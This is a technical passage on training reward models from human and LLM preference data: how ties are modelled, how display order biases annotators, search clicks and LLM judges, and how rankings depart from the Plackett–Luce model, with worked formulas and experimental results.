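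The odds fall because of rankings such as those in which A and C tie above B. The comparison between A and B is kept, but the probability of this outcome depends on the square root of A's strength, since A shares first place. Such outcomes favour A over B by only √2 to 1, and they are pooled with outcomes where A or B comes first alone, which favour A more strongly. Fitting the complete tie model would avoid this bias if the model is right, but the loss would be more complicated, since the first choice from nine responses has 511 possible results instead of nine.

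Turner and colleagues distinguish this model from the approach used by the R package ROlogit, in which a tie reflects imprecise measurement. One of the strict orders is correct, but the annotator hasn't said which. The probability of A and B tied above C is then the sum of the Plackett–Luce probabilities of A > B > C and B > A > C.

Under this interpretation, a tie is a partial ranking, and its effect depends on where it occurs. If annotators always leave the top two of three responses unordered, they identify only the worst, and the remaining pairs exaggerate the gaps. The remaining pairs give the right odds if annotators instead always leave the bottom two unordered, which identifies only the best.

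Ties also affect the weight of the remaining pairs. If an annotator ties eight of nine responses and ranks the ninth below them, 8 of the 36 pairs remain. Dividing the loss by the number of remaining pairs gives each a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/36 for a pair from a ranking without ties. Dividing by 36 in both cases gives every pair the same weight, but gives the prompt with ties less total weight.

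### The WMT ranking dispute

Researchers in machine translation argued about the same conversion years before RLHF. At the annual Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), annotators ranked five systems' translations of a sentence, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into ten pairs. They scored each system by the share of its comparisons that it won or tied, so a tie counted as much as a win.

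Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) criticised this score in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* for favouring systems whose output resembled that of many others, since similar translations often tie. They proposed ignoring ties and dividing a system's wins by its wins plus losses.

The way ties are counted can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the first system has 30 wins, 30 losses and 40 ties, and the second has 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties. The original score, which counts ties as wins, puts the first system ahead by 70% to 65%. The second system leads by 61% to 50% if ties are excluded, and by 60% to 50% if each tie counts as half a win.

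Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, extended the analysis to all the ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011. He looked for the order of systems that contradicted the annotators' pairwise preferences as little as possible, with ties counting for neither side. Some of the resulting orders differed considerably from the published ones.

By then WMT had several plausible rankings of the same systems and no agreed way to choose between them. Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, proposed comparing the methods by how well they predicted judgements not used to fit them. They also modelled ties explicitly. In their model, each translation's quality varies around its system's average, and the annotator declares a tie when two translations are close enough in quality. This is the same idea as Rao and Kupper's threshold, with normally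 distributed noise.

Engineers can choose a treatment of ties for reward models too by comparing how well each treatment predicts test data, provided the data includes ties. A test set without ties can't show whether a model exaggerates the gap between similar responses.

### Experiments with DPO

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models. In their largest translation experiment, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs, half of them ties.

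Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as preferred, made the model's translations worse. Adding them with either tie model produced translations about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original.

The treatment of ties had a large effect on the implied rewards. On tied pairs from a separate test set, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave reward gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of that size means near certainty about which translation is better. Adding ties to the training data reduced the standard deviation to 4.8 with ordinary DPO, 2.0 with the Davidson version and 1.3 with the Rao–Kupper version. The missing ties may not explain all of the difference, because the clear pairs compare the best translation with the worst, which by itself widens the gaps.

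Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, also uses the Rao–Kupper formula in DPO. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, replacing 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the clear pairs with ties. TODO had a higher average score than DPO over six benchmarks in all eight comparisons.

Much of this advantage probably doesn't come from ties. The largest difference for the Mistral model, 71.0 against 66.2, occurred when the training data had no ties. In that case TODO is just DPO with a fixed margin that the preferred response must exceed. For Llama 3, the differences were between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

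A further comparison tested the Mistral models on their accuracy at picking the preferred response.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Ties reduced DPO's accuracy on both datasets. They improved TODO's accuracy on Chatbot Arena, where people had declared the ties, but not on UltraFeedback, where a tie meant that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. The differences are small, and an accuracy near 77% on the 1,500 UltraFeedback test pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The threshold α also needs to be chosen carefully, because training on UltraFeedback without ties failed to converge when α was 0.8 or more.

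Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties, so they used the language models Llama 3 and Qwen2 to find tied pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of over 160,000 comparisons. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with different shares of ties. The Rao–Kupper version of DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share rose, with its largest advantage when every pair was a tie. That last comparison favours the Rao–Kupper version, because ordinary DPO then learns only from pairs whose labels mean little.

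They also tried to correct the gaps learned from data without ties. With θ = 5, their method beat ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 54% with Qwen2. But the algorithm as they describe it corrects in the wrong direction. It enlarges the model's gap before applying the Bradley–Terry loss, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller gap. In the example, the learned gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.33 instead of rising to 0.49. The improvement probably has another cause, such as a change in how strongly each pair affects training.

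### Experiments with reward models

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue for a simpler treatment. They label a tie 0.5, counting it as half a win for each response, and extend the idea to finer labels such as 0.75 for "slightly better". This is correct if the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. For example, if 80% prefer it, annotators could declare it the winner 60% of the time and a tie 40%, which averages to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To make real labels fit this assumption, they suggest telling annotators what percentage each option stands for.

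People who prefer to count ties as half wins consider the Rao–Kupper model needlessly complicated, because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties and the threshold is one more setting to tune. But using half wins still requires an assumption about what a tie means. In the example, half wins are correct only if 60% of people would choose A when forced to pick one.

Their experiments used a large reward model in place of annotators, so the true preference probabilities were known and the assumption held by design. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. When the labels included ties, accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, rose from 76.7% to 80.2% for the smaller model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the larger one. Adding two more levels of preference helped only slightly.

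A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the training set at 32,768 pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy and cross-entropy, which is the average log loss measured against the true probabilities. Lower cross-entropy is better, and giving every pair a probability of 0.5 results in 0.693.

| Share of ties | Accuracy, 1B model | Cross-entropy, 1B model | Accuracy, 2B model | Cross-entropy, 2B model |
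|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 1.04 | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 0.33 | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.42 | 82.8% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.53 | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Accuracy hardly changed as the share of ties rose from 0% to 75%. Without ties, both models usually identified the better response, but their probabilities were so overconfident that they were worse than a constant 0.5. When every comparison was a tie, the models learned to give every response the same reward.

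The lack of a tie option can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, the smaller model's cross-entropy was 0.574 with binary labels, almost the same as the 0.572 with ties. Those binary labels were drawn at random from the true probabilities, so labels for close pairs went both ways, which kept the learned gaps small. A training set of only clear winners doesn't have these mixed labels to limit the gaps.

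## Bias from the order in which responses are shown

Annotators who can't decide between two responses may choose the one shown first. A reward model receives only the text, not the display order, so training may treat that choice as evidence of quality. Web search researchers have studied the same problem since the early 2000s, because search engines learn from clicks, and people click more on results near the top of the page.

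### How position affects clicks

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka et al., 2005) tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Google usually puts the better result first, so this difference alone does not show that position affected their clicks.

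The team therefore recruited 22 more students and secretly varied the order of their search results. Some saw Google's normal order, some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges saw the results in random order and compared how relevant the results looked. The table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the searches in which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

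| More relevant result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

Students usually chose the first result even when the second was more relevant. These counts fit well with a simple model in which the more relevant result has a reward g higher than the other and the first result gets a bonus b. The log-odds of choosing the first result are then b + g if it is the more relevant one and b − g if it is the less relevant one. The counts give ln(34/2) = 2.83 and ln(15/9) = 0.51, so b is about 1.7 and g about 1.2, each with a standard error of about 0.4. For equally relevant results, the model predicts odds of 5.3 to 1 in favour of the first, and the observed odds were 5 to 1.

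Joachims and colleagues call this effect trust bias, because users seem to trust the search engine to put good results first. Relevance still affected clicks. When the results were shown in reverse order, students clicked further down the page, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66, and made fewer clicks per search, 0.64 instead of 0.80.

Users may also never reach the lower results. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the live rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations for the effect of position. The cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result, best explained the effect at the top ranks. Models in which attention declines down the page, or in which some users click the top result whatever it is, fitted poorly.

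If q_j is the chance that a user finds result j worthwhile on reading it, the cascade model gives

P(click on result k) = (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_(k−1)) × q_k

With three equally good results and q = 0.5, the click rates are 50%, 25% and 12.5%, so the top result gets four times as many clicks as the third. If the top result improves to q = 0.9, the second result's click rate falls from 25% to 5%. The number of clicks a result loses by being lower on the list thus depends on what appears above it, which a fixed bonus for each position can't capture.

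### Turning clicks into pairs

To allow for both effects, Joachims and colleagues proposed extracting comparisons from clicks with a rule called "Click > Skip Above", which assumes that a user who clicks a result has also seen the results above it. If a user clicks the first, third and fifth of seven results, the rule yields three pairs: the third beats the second, and the fifth beats the second and the fourth. It yields no pairs involving the sixth and seventh results, which the user may not have seen.

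When the judges had a strict preference, these pairs agreed with it 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The agreement stayed about the same when the team swapped or reversed the results.

When a rule prefers a clicked result to the skipped results above it, every pair favours the result lower on the page, and a click on the top result produces no pairs. Suppose two results are equally good and A always appears directly above B. The rule produces a pair only when the user skips A and clicks B, so every pair favours B. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* that a ranking model trained on such pairs tends to reverse the order that users saw. The pairs can be 80% accurate and still have this bias, because accuracy is measured only on the pairs that the rule produces.

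Accuracy can also overstate how well a rule infers preferences. Joachims and colleagues tested another rule, which treats a clicked result as preferred to the unclicked one directly below it. It agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time in the first experiment. However, it would have agreed 62.4% of the time even if users had always clicked the top result without reading anything, because Google's order was mostly right. With the results reversed, the rule's agreement fell to 70.0%.

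### Three kinds of correction

The simplest correction is to randomise the order, so that no result benefits from its position on average. Search companies are reluctant to shuffle results because it makes the page worse for users, so they sometimes swap only neighbouring results, or randomise a small share of searches to measure the effect of position. Annotation projects don't have this problem, since shuffling responses doesn't make the annotator's work harder.

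Inverse-propensity weighting instead corrects clicks that users made on an ordered page. Let e_k be the propensity of position k, meaning the probability that a user looks at it. The corrected loss is

loss = Σ (loss for a clicked result at position k) / e_k

where the sum runs over all clicks. If users look at the fifth position only a quarter of the time, each click there counts four times, to make up for the clicks that the result would have received if everyone had seen it. A relevant result gets a click with probability e_k, so dividing by e_k cancels the effect of position on average.

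The method requires every position to have some chance of being seen, and engineers must know or estimate that chance. Rarely seen positions make the estimates noisy, because a few accidental clicks can receive large weights. The method also assumes that users click every relevant result they see and never click an irrelevant one, which trust bias contradicts.

Agarwal and colleagues relax that last assumption. In their model, a user who looks at position k clicks a relevant result with probability h_k and an irrelevant one with probability f_k. If v is the chance that the result is relevant, then

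P(click) = e_k × [h_k × v + f_k × (1 − v)]

They fitted the model to millions of searches in Gmail and Google Drive, each showing five or six results. Users rarely passed over a relevant result they had seen, whatever its position, but they clicked irrelevant results much more often near the top. In a live Gmail test with about 100 million searches per method, correcting for this bias increased the share of searches with a click by 0.33% compared with ordinary propensity weights estimated from randomised results. The gain was small but statistically significant.

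*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that dividing by a propensity can't remove trust bias. In Agarwal and colleagues' formula, an irrelevant result still gets clicks with probability e_k × f_k, and dividing by a propensity leaves this above zero. An affine correction fixes this by subtracting e_k × f_k before dividing. Suppose everyone looks at the top result and clicks it 100% of the time if it is relevant and 30% of the time if it is not. The correction subtracts 0.3 from the click rate and divides by 0.7, the difference between the two rates. An irrelevant result's click rate becomes (0.3 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0, and a relevant result's becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.7 = 1.

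Hu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased LambdaMART*, extended propensity weighting to pairs. They compare each clicked result at position i with each unclicked result at position j, and divide the pair's loss by two ratios:

corrected pair loss = loss / (t_i⁺ × t_j⁻)

Here t_i⁺ is the probability of a click at position i divided by the probability that the result there is relevant. t_j⁻ is the probability of no click at position j divided by the probability that the result there is irrelevant. The algorithm alternates between training the ranking model and updating the ratios, so it doesn't need a separate experiment to measure position bias.

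The method treats each ratio as a constant for its position, which is hard to justify because t_j⁻ also depends on how likely the result is to be relevant. Suppose users look at a position half the time and click every relevant result they see there, but no irrelevant ones. A result with an 80% chance of being relevant then goes unclicked 60% of the time, which is 3 times its 20% chance of being irrelevant. If the chance of being relevant is only 20%, the result goes unclicked 90% of the time, about 1.1 times its 80% chance of being irrelevant.

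Hu and colleagues' correction nevertheless worked well on simulated clicks. They used a public dataset of 29,921 Yahoo searches with human relevance labels, and simulated users who sometimes missed lower results. They scored the rankings by NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when more relevant results come first. For the top result alone, training on raw clicks scored 0.658, training with the correction 0.717, and training on the human labels 0.745. The correction therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between raw clicks and human labels. They also report that it improved relevance in a live test at the Chinese news app Jinri Toutiao.

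### Results on real search logs

These corrections do well in simulations because the simulated users behave much as the corrections assume. Baidu, the Chinese search company, allowed a harder test by releasing data from 1.2 billion searches, along with expert relevance ratings for about 400,000 results. In tests published with the dataset, none of four standard corrections clearly beat a model trained on raw clicks.

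In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) doubted the original experiments because a random order of the results scored higher than every model tested. They also found that about 20% of the documents were placeholders with no useful content. After cleaning the data, they tuned each method and repeated the comparison.

Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers, and all showed a strong preference for the top of the page. Correcting for this bias made click predictions more accurate but hardly improved agreement with the experts' ratings. Pairwise debiasing, Hu and colleagues' method, was no better than the same ranking loss without the correction, and sometimes worse.

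When Hager and colleagues trained whole language models on the clicks, the corrections had large but inconsistent effects. The scores below are discounted cumulative gain, an unnormalised version of NDCG. A random order scores about 6.7.

| Loss | No correction | Inverse-propensity weighting | Another correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result scored separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Results on a page compared together | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

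Inverse-propensity weighting made both models worse, and the best model used no correction. In the reranking experiments, a traditional formula that matches words in the search to words in the document beat every click-trained model.

Hager and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Baidu's own ranking was already strong, and the methods that did best tended to agree closely with its order. Only 12.7% of the searches that experts rated appeared in the training data. Experts and ordinary users may also disagree about what is relevant, in which case a better model of clicks would not bring the ranking closer to the experts' ratings.

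Another problem is that an unclicked result is often as good as a clicked one. In the Baidu searches with clicks studied in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of users clicked one result and most of the rest clicked two, even when the page had many relevant results. The paper's correction gives less weight to pages where relevant results seem likely to have gone unclicked.

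On 5,201 test searches, it achieved an NDCG of 0.502 over the top ten results, compared with 0.495 for raw clicks and 0.493 for ordinary propensity weighting. The worst method scored 0.409. It used pairs of clicked and unclicked results, and gave more weight to unclicked results that users had probably seen. Those results are near the top, where Baidu puts its most relevant pages, so the method treated many good results as bad ones.

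*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) points out that engineers can measure how much position bias remains in a ranking model without knowing how much it reduces the quality of the results.

These studies suggest that a correction that predicts annotators' choices more accurately may not improve the rewards a model learns. A correction designed for one kind of behaviour can also make matters worse when people behave differently.

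### A position bonus in rankings of responses

In a complete ranking, the annotator places every response, so there are no missing clicks to correct for, and a bonus added to the reward models position bias better than a propensity does. Suppose annotators follow Plackett–Luce but add a bonus b to the reward of the response at the top of the screen, which multiplies that response's strength by e^b.

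In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, a bonus of 1 raises C's strength from 1 to 2.72 when C is shown at the top. The odds of A over C fall from 4 to 1.47, and the odds of B over C fall from 2 to 0.74, so C beats B more often than not. The odds of A over B stay the same. With nine responses, the bonus affects the eight pairs that contain the response shown at the top, or 22% of the 36 pairs.

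If the software always puts the same kind of response at the top, such as the newest model's, the reward model learns to score that kind of text higher because of the advantage its position gave it. More data collected this way only makes the model more certain to learn this error. Randomising the order prevents it, because every kind of response is then equally likely to benefit from the top position.

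Randomising does not restore the true reward gap, however. Suppose annotators see two responses, A's reward is higher by 1, and the first response gets a bonus of 1. When A comes first, the log-odds in its favour are 2, and A wins 88% of the time. When B comes first, the log-odds are 0, and A wins 50% of the time. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. For a true gap g and a bonus b, the pairwise loss learns

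learned gap = g + ln[ (e^g + c) / (1 + c × e^g) ], where c = (e^b + e^(−b))/2

| True gap | Learned gap, bonus 0.5 | Learned gap, bonus 1 | Learned gap, bonus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

The gap shrinks because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. The bonus helps a response that is already ahead less than it helps one that is behind. Small gaps shrink by the largest proportion, so a strong bonus makes subtle differences in quality especially hard to learn.

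The formula is the same as the one for annotators who follow the Rao–Kupper tie model but must choose at random when undecided, with the bonus in place of the tie threshold. The formulas match because undecided annotators who always take the first response behave exactly as if it had a bonus equal to the threshold. A forced choice can therefore produce position bias even if annotators don't favor the first response when they can tell the two apart.

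If annotators favour only the response shown first, longer lists reduce the effect of that bias. With nine responses in random order, a given pair includes the first response only two times in nine, and a true reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.95. If annotators' favour instead declines gradually down the page, most pairs are affected and a longer list helps less.

Engineers who record where each response appeared can avoid the shrinkage by fitting the position bonuses along with the rewards. The pairwise loss then uses σ(r_i − r_j + b_i − b_j), where b_i is the bonus for the position of response i. After training, they discard the bonuses and keep the rewards. Search engineers use a similar model with separate parts for relevance and position, and it was the only correction that helped the pointwise language model in Hager and colleagues' experiment. The order must still vary independently of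 the responses' quality, or training can't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality.

Annotators may also differ in how order affects them. If half of them favour the first of two responses by 1 and the other half favour the second by 1, the average bonus is zero, so a shared bonus would correct nothing and a gap of 1 would still shrink to 0.80. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) developed propensity weights that allow for differences between search users, and found that they worked better in experiments with simulated and real clicks. An annotation project could similarly fit a bonus for each annotator, if each ranks enough prompts.

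Randomisation also relies on averaging. With only one ranking per prompt, each response appears in a single position, and nothing within that prompt offsets its position bonus. Among nine equally good responses, a bonus of 1 gives the one displayed at the top an average of 5.8 wins instead of 4. This advantage can average out only across prompts, if similar responses appeared in other positions. A reward model that memorises individual rankings also memorises the effect of their display order. Showing the same responses to two annotators in opposite orders would reduce the problem but double the annotation cost.

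### Language models as judges

Language models that judge pairs of responses often favour one position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for such judges, showed them each pair in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2%. They gave the same verdict in both orders in only 64.8%. The bias was strongest in two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. It was also stronger when judges assessed relevance than when they assessed how natural the text sounded.

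Position bias also affects more capable models. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose the original in one order but not in the other, and each model's errors usually favoured one position. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, but it was not just guessing. When it was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. Even when models chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed how confident they were and how long they reasoned.

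A common remedy is to show the judge each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) did this for 500 pairs and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. This is a cautious way to compare two systems, but it can distort a reward model if engineers then drop the ties.

Suppose again that the true gap g and the bonus b are both 1, and that the judge's two verdicts are independent. A wins in both orders 44% of the time, B wins in both 6% of the time, and the verdicts disagree in the other 50%. Dropping the disagreements leaves odds of about 7.4 to 1 for A, which gives a learned gap of 2. A's odds in the two orders are e^(g+b) and e^(g−b), and their product is e^(2g), so dropping disagreements doubles the gap whatever the size of the bonus.

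If the judge's two verdicts instead depend on the same noisy impression of the responses, the learned gap is 1.43, still larger than the true gap of 1. Counting each disagreement as half a win for each response gives a gap of 0.80 when the verdicts are independent, the same as training on both verdicts separately. Fitting a position bonus to the two verdicts would recover the true gap.

Position can matter less when a model ranks a list. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) collected 15,000 rankings from language-model judges, with five judges each ranking five responses to each of 3,000 questions. Each position would receive 20% of first places if there were no bias, and the observed shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. The correlation between display position and final rank was only 0.047. For responses of equal quality, being in the best position rather than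 the worst is equivalent to a reward bonus of about 0.22. If the order were randomised, a bias of this size would shrink small reward gaps by only about 1%. This result comes from one setup, so it doesn't show that listwise judging is generally less biased.

Rating each response separately avoids bias from response order, but the order of the scores in the rating scale can still affect a judge's ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which the scores were listed. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often, Gemma-3-27B chose the fifth too often, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Placing each score in every position equally often brought the ratings of the strongly biased models closer to human judgements, but made no clear difference for the others.

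Many training methods turn such ratings into pairs. If the options on the scale always appear in the same order, the bias pushes all the ratings in the same direction, so much of it cancels when engineers compare the ratings of two responses. But the bias can also crowd the ratings together at one end of the scale, which creates extra ties and hides differences in quality.

### Evidence from human annotators

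Little direct evidence shows how display order affects people who rank long lists of model responses. In a similar task, judges in a study by Joachims and colleagues ordered about ten search results by how promising they looked. The researchers shuffled the lists to prevent an order effect but did not report whether one remained. Agreement between judges fell from 89.5% to 82.5% when they ordered larger sets that combined the results of several searches. The researchers suggest that the larger sets and a less concise task made judging harder, which would make position more likely to influence the judges' choices.

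Clicks are only a rough guide to deliberate ranking. The cascade effect should be weaker in annotation than in search, because an annotator has to place every response, whereas a search user can stop after finding one useful page. Trust bias should also be weaker, because search users have good reason to trust the order of results and annotators who know the order is random do not. The InstructGPT procedure further reduced the risk of order bias by having annotators rate each response separately before ranking them.

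Some of the pressures on search users still apply to annotators. In the eye-tracking study, only the first five or six results fitted on the screen, and users gave the rest much less attention. Nine long responses would need far more scrolling than ten short search results. An annotator who is paid by the task may read the first few responses closely and skim the others, or settle on an early favourite and look only for something clearly better. Asking only for the best response makes this easier, since the annotator can stop reading early and still submit a complete answer.

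Projects that randomise and record display order can measure the effect with data they already have. Without position bias, each of nine positions should receive 11.1% of the first-place rankings. If the responses are equally good, a bonus of 0.5 for the top position would raise its share to 17.1%. With 1,000 rankings, the standard error of that share is about 1 percentage point, so a fairly small project would detect a bonus of this size.

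## When annotators do not rank as the model assumes

Randomising the display order protects against position bias, but annotators can also depart from the Plackett–Luce model in ways that no change to the display would fix. If the model holds, the same rewards minimise both the pairwise loss and the Plackett–Luce loss, so the choice between them affects only precision. The two losses generally lead to different rewards when the model fails, however much data there is, because the pairwise loss still depends only on each response's average number of wins.

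The pairwise and Plackett–Luce losses can even give the highest reward to different responses. Suppose 52% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 48% rank them C, B, A, instead of the even split in an earlier example. The pairwise loss now gives A the highest reward, 0.05 above B, while the Plackett–Luce loss still gives B the highest reward, 0.28 above A.

Han and Xu describe the Plackett–Luce model as combining two conditions. One is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, also known as Luce's choice axiom. The other is that people build a ranking from the top down, making each choice independently and with the same item strengths. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018) uses an extended model in which people may fill in the ranks in another order, such as first place,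 then last, then the middle.

### Errors with a different shape

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a judge perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks the one that seems best. He assumed the errors were normally distributed, though he thought other distributions were worth trying. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the Plackett–Luce model for rankings.

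Bradley–Terry errors and normal errors are hard to distinguish from pairwise comparisons. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes a table in Luce's 1959 book in which their predictions are virtually identical. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 80.0% of the time, and normal errors predict 80.6%. The predictions differ much only for very lopsided pairs. If nine responses are ordered so that each beats the next two times in three, Bradley–Terry gives the worst a 1 in 257 chance of beating the best, compared with about 1 in 3,500 for normal errors.

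Yellott proved that errors other than Gumbel can also produce Bradley–Terry exactly, although the alternatives are contrived. But once people choose from three options as well as two, Gumbel errors are the only ones that satisfy Luce's axiom, as long as the errors are independent and have the same shape for every option. So pairwise data can fit Bradley–Terry without showing that rankings follow Plackett–Luce.

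Yellott offers an intuitive test of the axiom. Someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then between several identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same, and he proved that only Gumbel errors guarantee this. With normal errors, if each cup gets its own error, extra cups raise the chance of choosing the drink the person likes best.

Normally distributed errors change the odds at each stage of a ranking. In the table, the errors are scaled so that A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 2 to 1 odds of beating C, when each pair is compared separately.

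| Pair | Odds in separate pairs | Odds of coming first | Odds of coming second, after the third response came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| A over C | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| B over C | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Under Plackett–Luce, all three columns would be the same. With normal errors, the first choice separates the responses more sharply than a standalone comparison does, and the next choice separates them less sharply. These differences balance out when engineers keep every pair, because the order of A and B depends only on how the annotator perceives those two. A therefore ranks above B exactly as often as it would win a standalone comparison.

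Full breaking is therefore slightly more accurate here. The true gaps between A and B and between B and C are equal. Training with the pairwise loss gives 0.70 for both, while training with the Plackett–Luce loss gives 0.70 for the first and 0.66 for the second. An error this small would rarely matter in practice.

Human judgements have not always satisfied Luce's axiom in direct tests. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), two undergraduates judged the loudness of eight sounds on an eight-category scale. Their judgements departed substantially from Luce's choice model, especially when payoffs encouraged certain answers, but not significantly from a Thurstone model. However, a study of two people judging loudness is weak evidence about annotators who rank text.

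### Less reliable lower ranks

Horse racing offers a good test of whether first choices predict lower ranks, because the bets give an estimate of each horse's chance of winning. Harville proposed in 1973 that if horse i wins with probability π_i, then

P(i first, j second) = π_i × π_j / (1 − π_i)

This is the Plackett–Luce formula applied to a race. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008) review how well it fits racing data in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*. It had a systematic bias in Hong Kong data, and Henery's model, which assumes normally distributed running times, fitted clearly better. Data from the Meadowlands track in the United States led to a similar conclusion. In Japanese data, Stern's model, which assumes gamma-distributed times, fitted better than either.

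Bets are an imperfect guide to a horse's chances. Lo and Bacon-Shone found that gamblers at the American and Japanese tracks bet too little on favourites, which could distort the test. They did not find this pattern in Hong Kong, so it is unlikely to explain the poor fit there. Models that fit better did not always give better returns. The Henery and Stern models did so in the long term at some tracks, but Harville's did slightly better for one type of bet in a small dataset.

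The normal and gamma models require difficult calculations, so Lo and Bacon-Shone suggest a shortcut. To predict second place, they raise each remaining horse's chance of winning to a power λ before applying Harville's formula, and they use a different power for third place. A power below 1 brings the horses' chances closer together.

William Benter, who developed a computerised betting system, published a model in 1994 that makes the same kind of correction. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, apply it to voters. At rank t,

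log-odds of choosing i over j = α_t × (r_i − r_j)

where α_t is 1 for the first choice and can fall towards 0 for later ones. If every α_t is 1, this is Plackett–Luce. If α_t is 0, people choose at random at that rank.

Gormley and Murphy fitted the model to a poll of 1,083 people taken a month before the 1997 Irish presidential election, which had five candidates. The estimates for the second, third and fourth choices were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99, so voters seemed to choose their lower preferences as carefully as their first. But the standard errors were between 0.10 and 0.15, so the estimates don't rule out a fall of about a fifth. In earlier work with more candidates, they had found values that differed from 1. They suggest that people are more certain when they rank fewer options. If so, annotators would be more likely to rank carelessly with nine responses than with four.

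Economists often see a similar pattern when they fit the Plackett–Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered logit, to survey data: the estimated effects of an option's features change with the number of ranks included. The usual explanation is that people rank their less preferred options incoherently. Yan and Yoo, in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, point out that assuming the wrong error distribution can produce the same pattern. For example, in the table of normal errors, the log-odds for second place are only about two-thirds of those for first place, so fitting Benter's model would give an α_2 of about 0.65, even though the annotator took the same care throughout.

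Real carelessness does more damage. Suppose annotators choose the best of three responses with strengths 4, 2 and 1, then order the other two at random. With unlimited data, the losses learn these gaps:

| Loss | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|
| True gaps | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pairwise loss, all pairs | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plackett–Luce, whole ranking | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Plackett–Luce, first choice only | 0.69 | 0.69 |

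Of the two losses that use the whole ranking, the listwise (Plackett–Luce) loss is less accurate because it gives relatively more weight to the lower ranks. When nine responses are equally good, the first choice contributes 14% of the listwise loss's curvature and the choice between the last two contributes 8%. For the pairwise loss, the shares are 22% and 3%.

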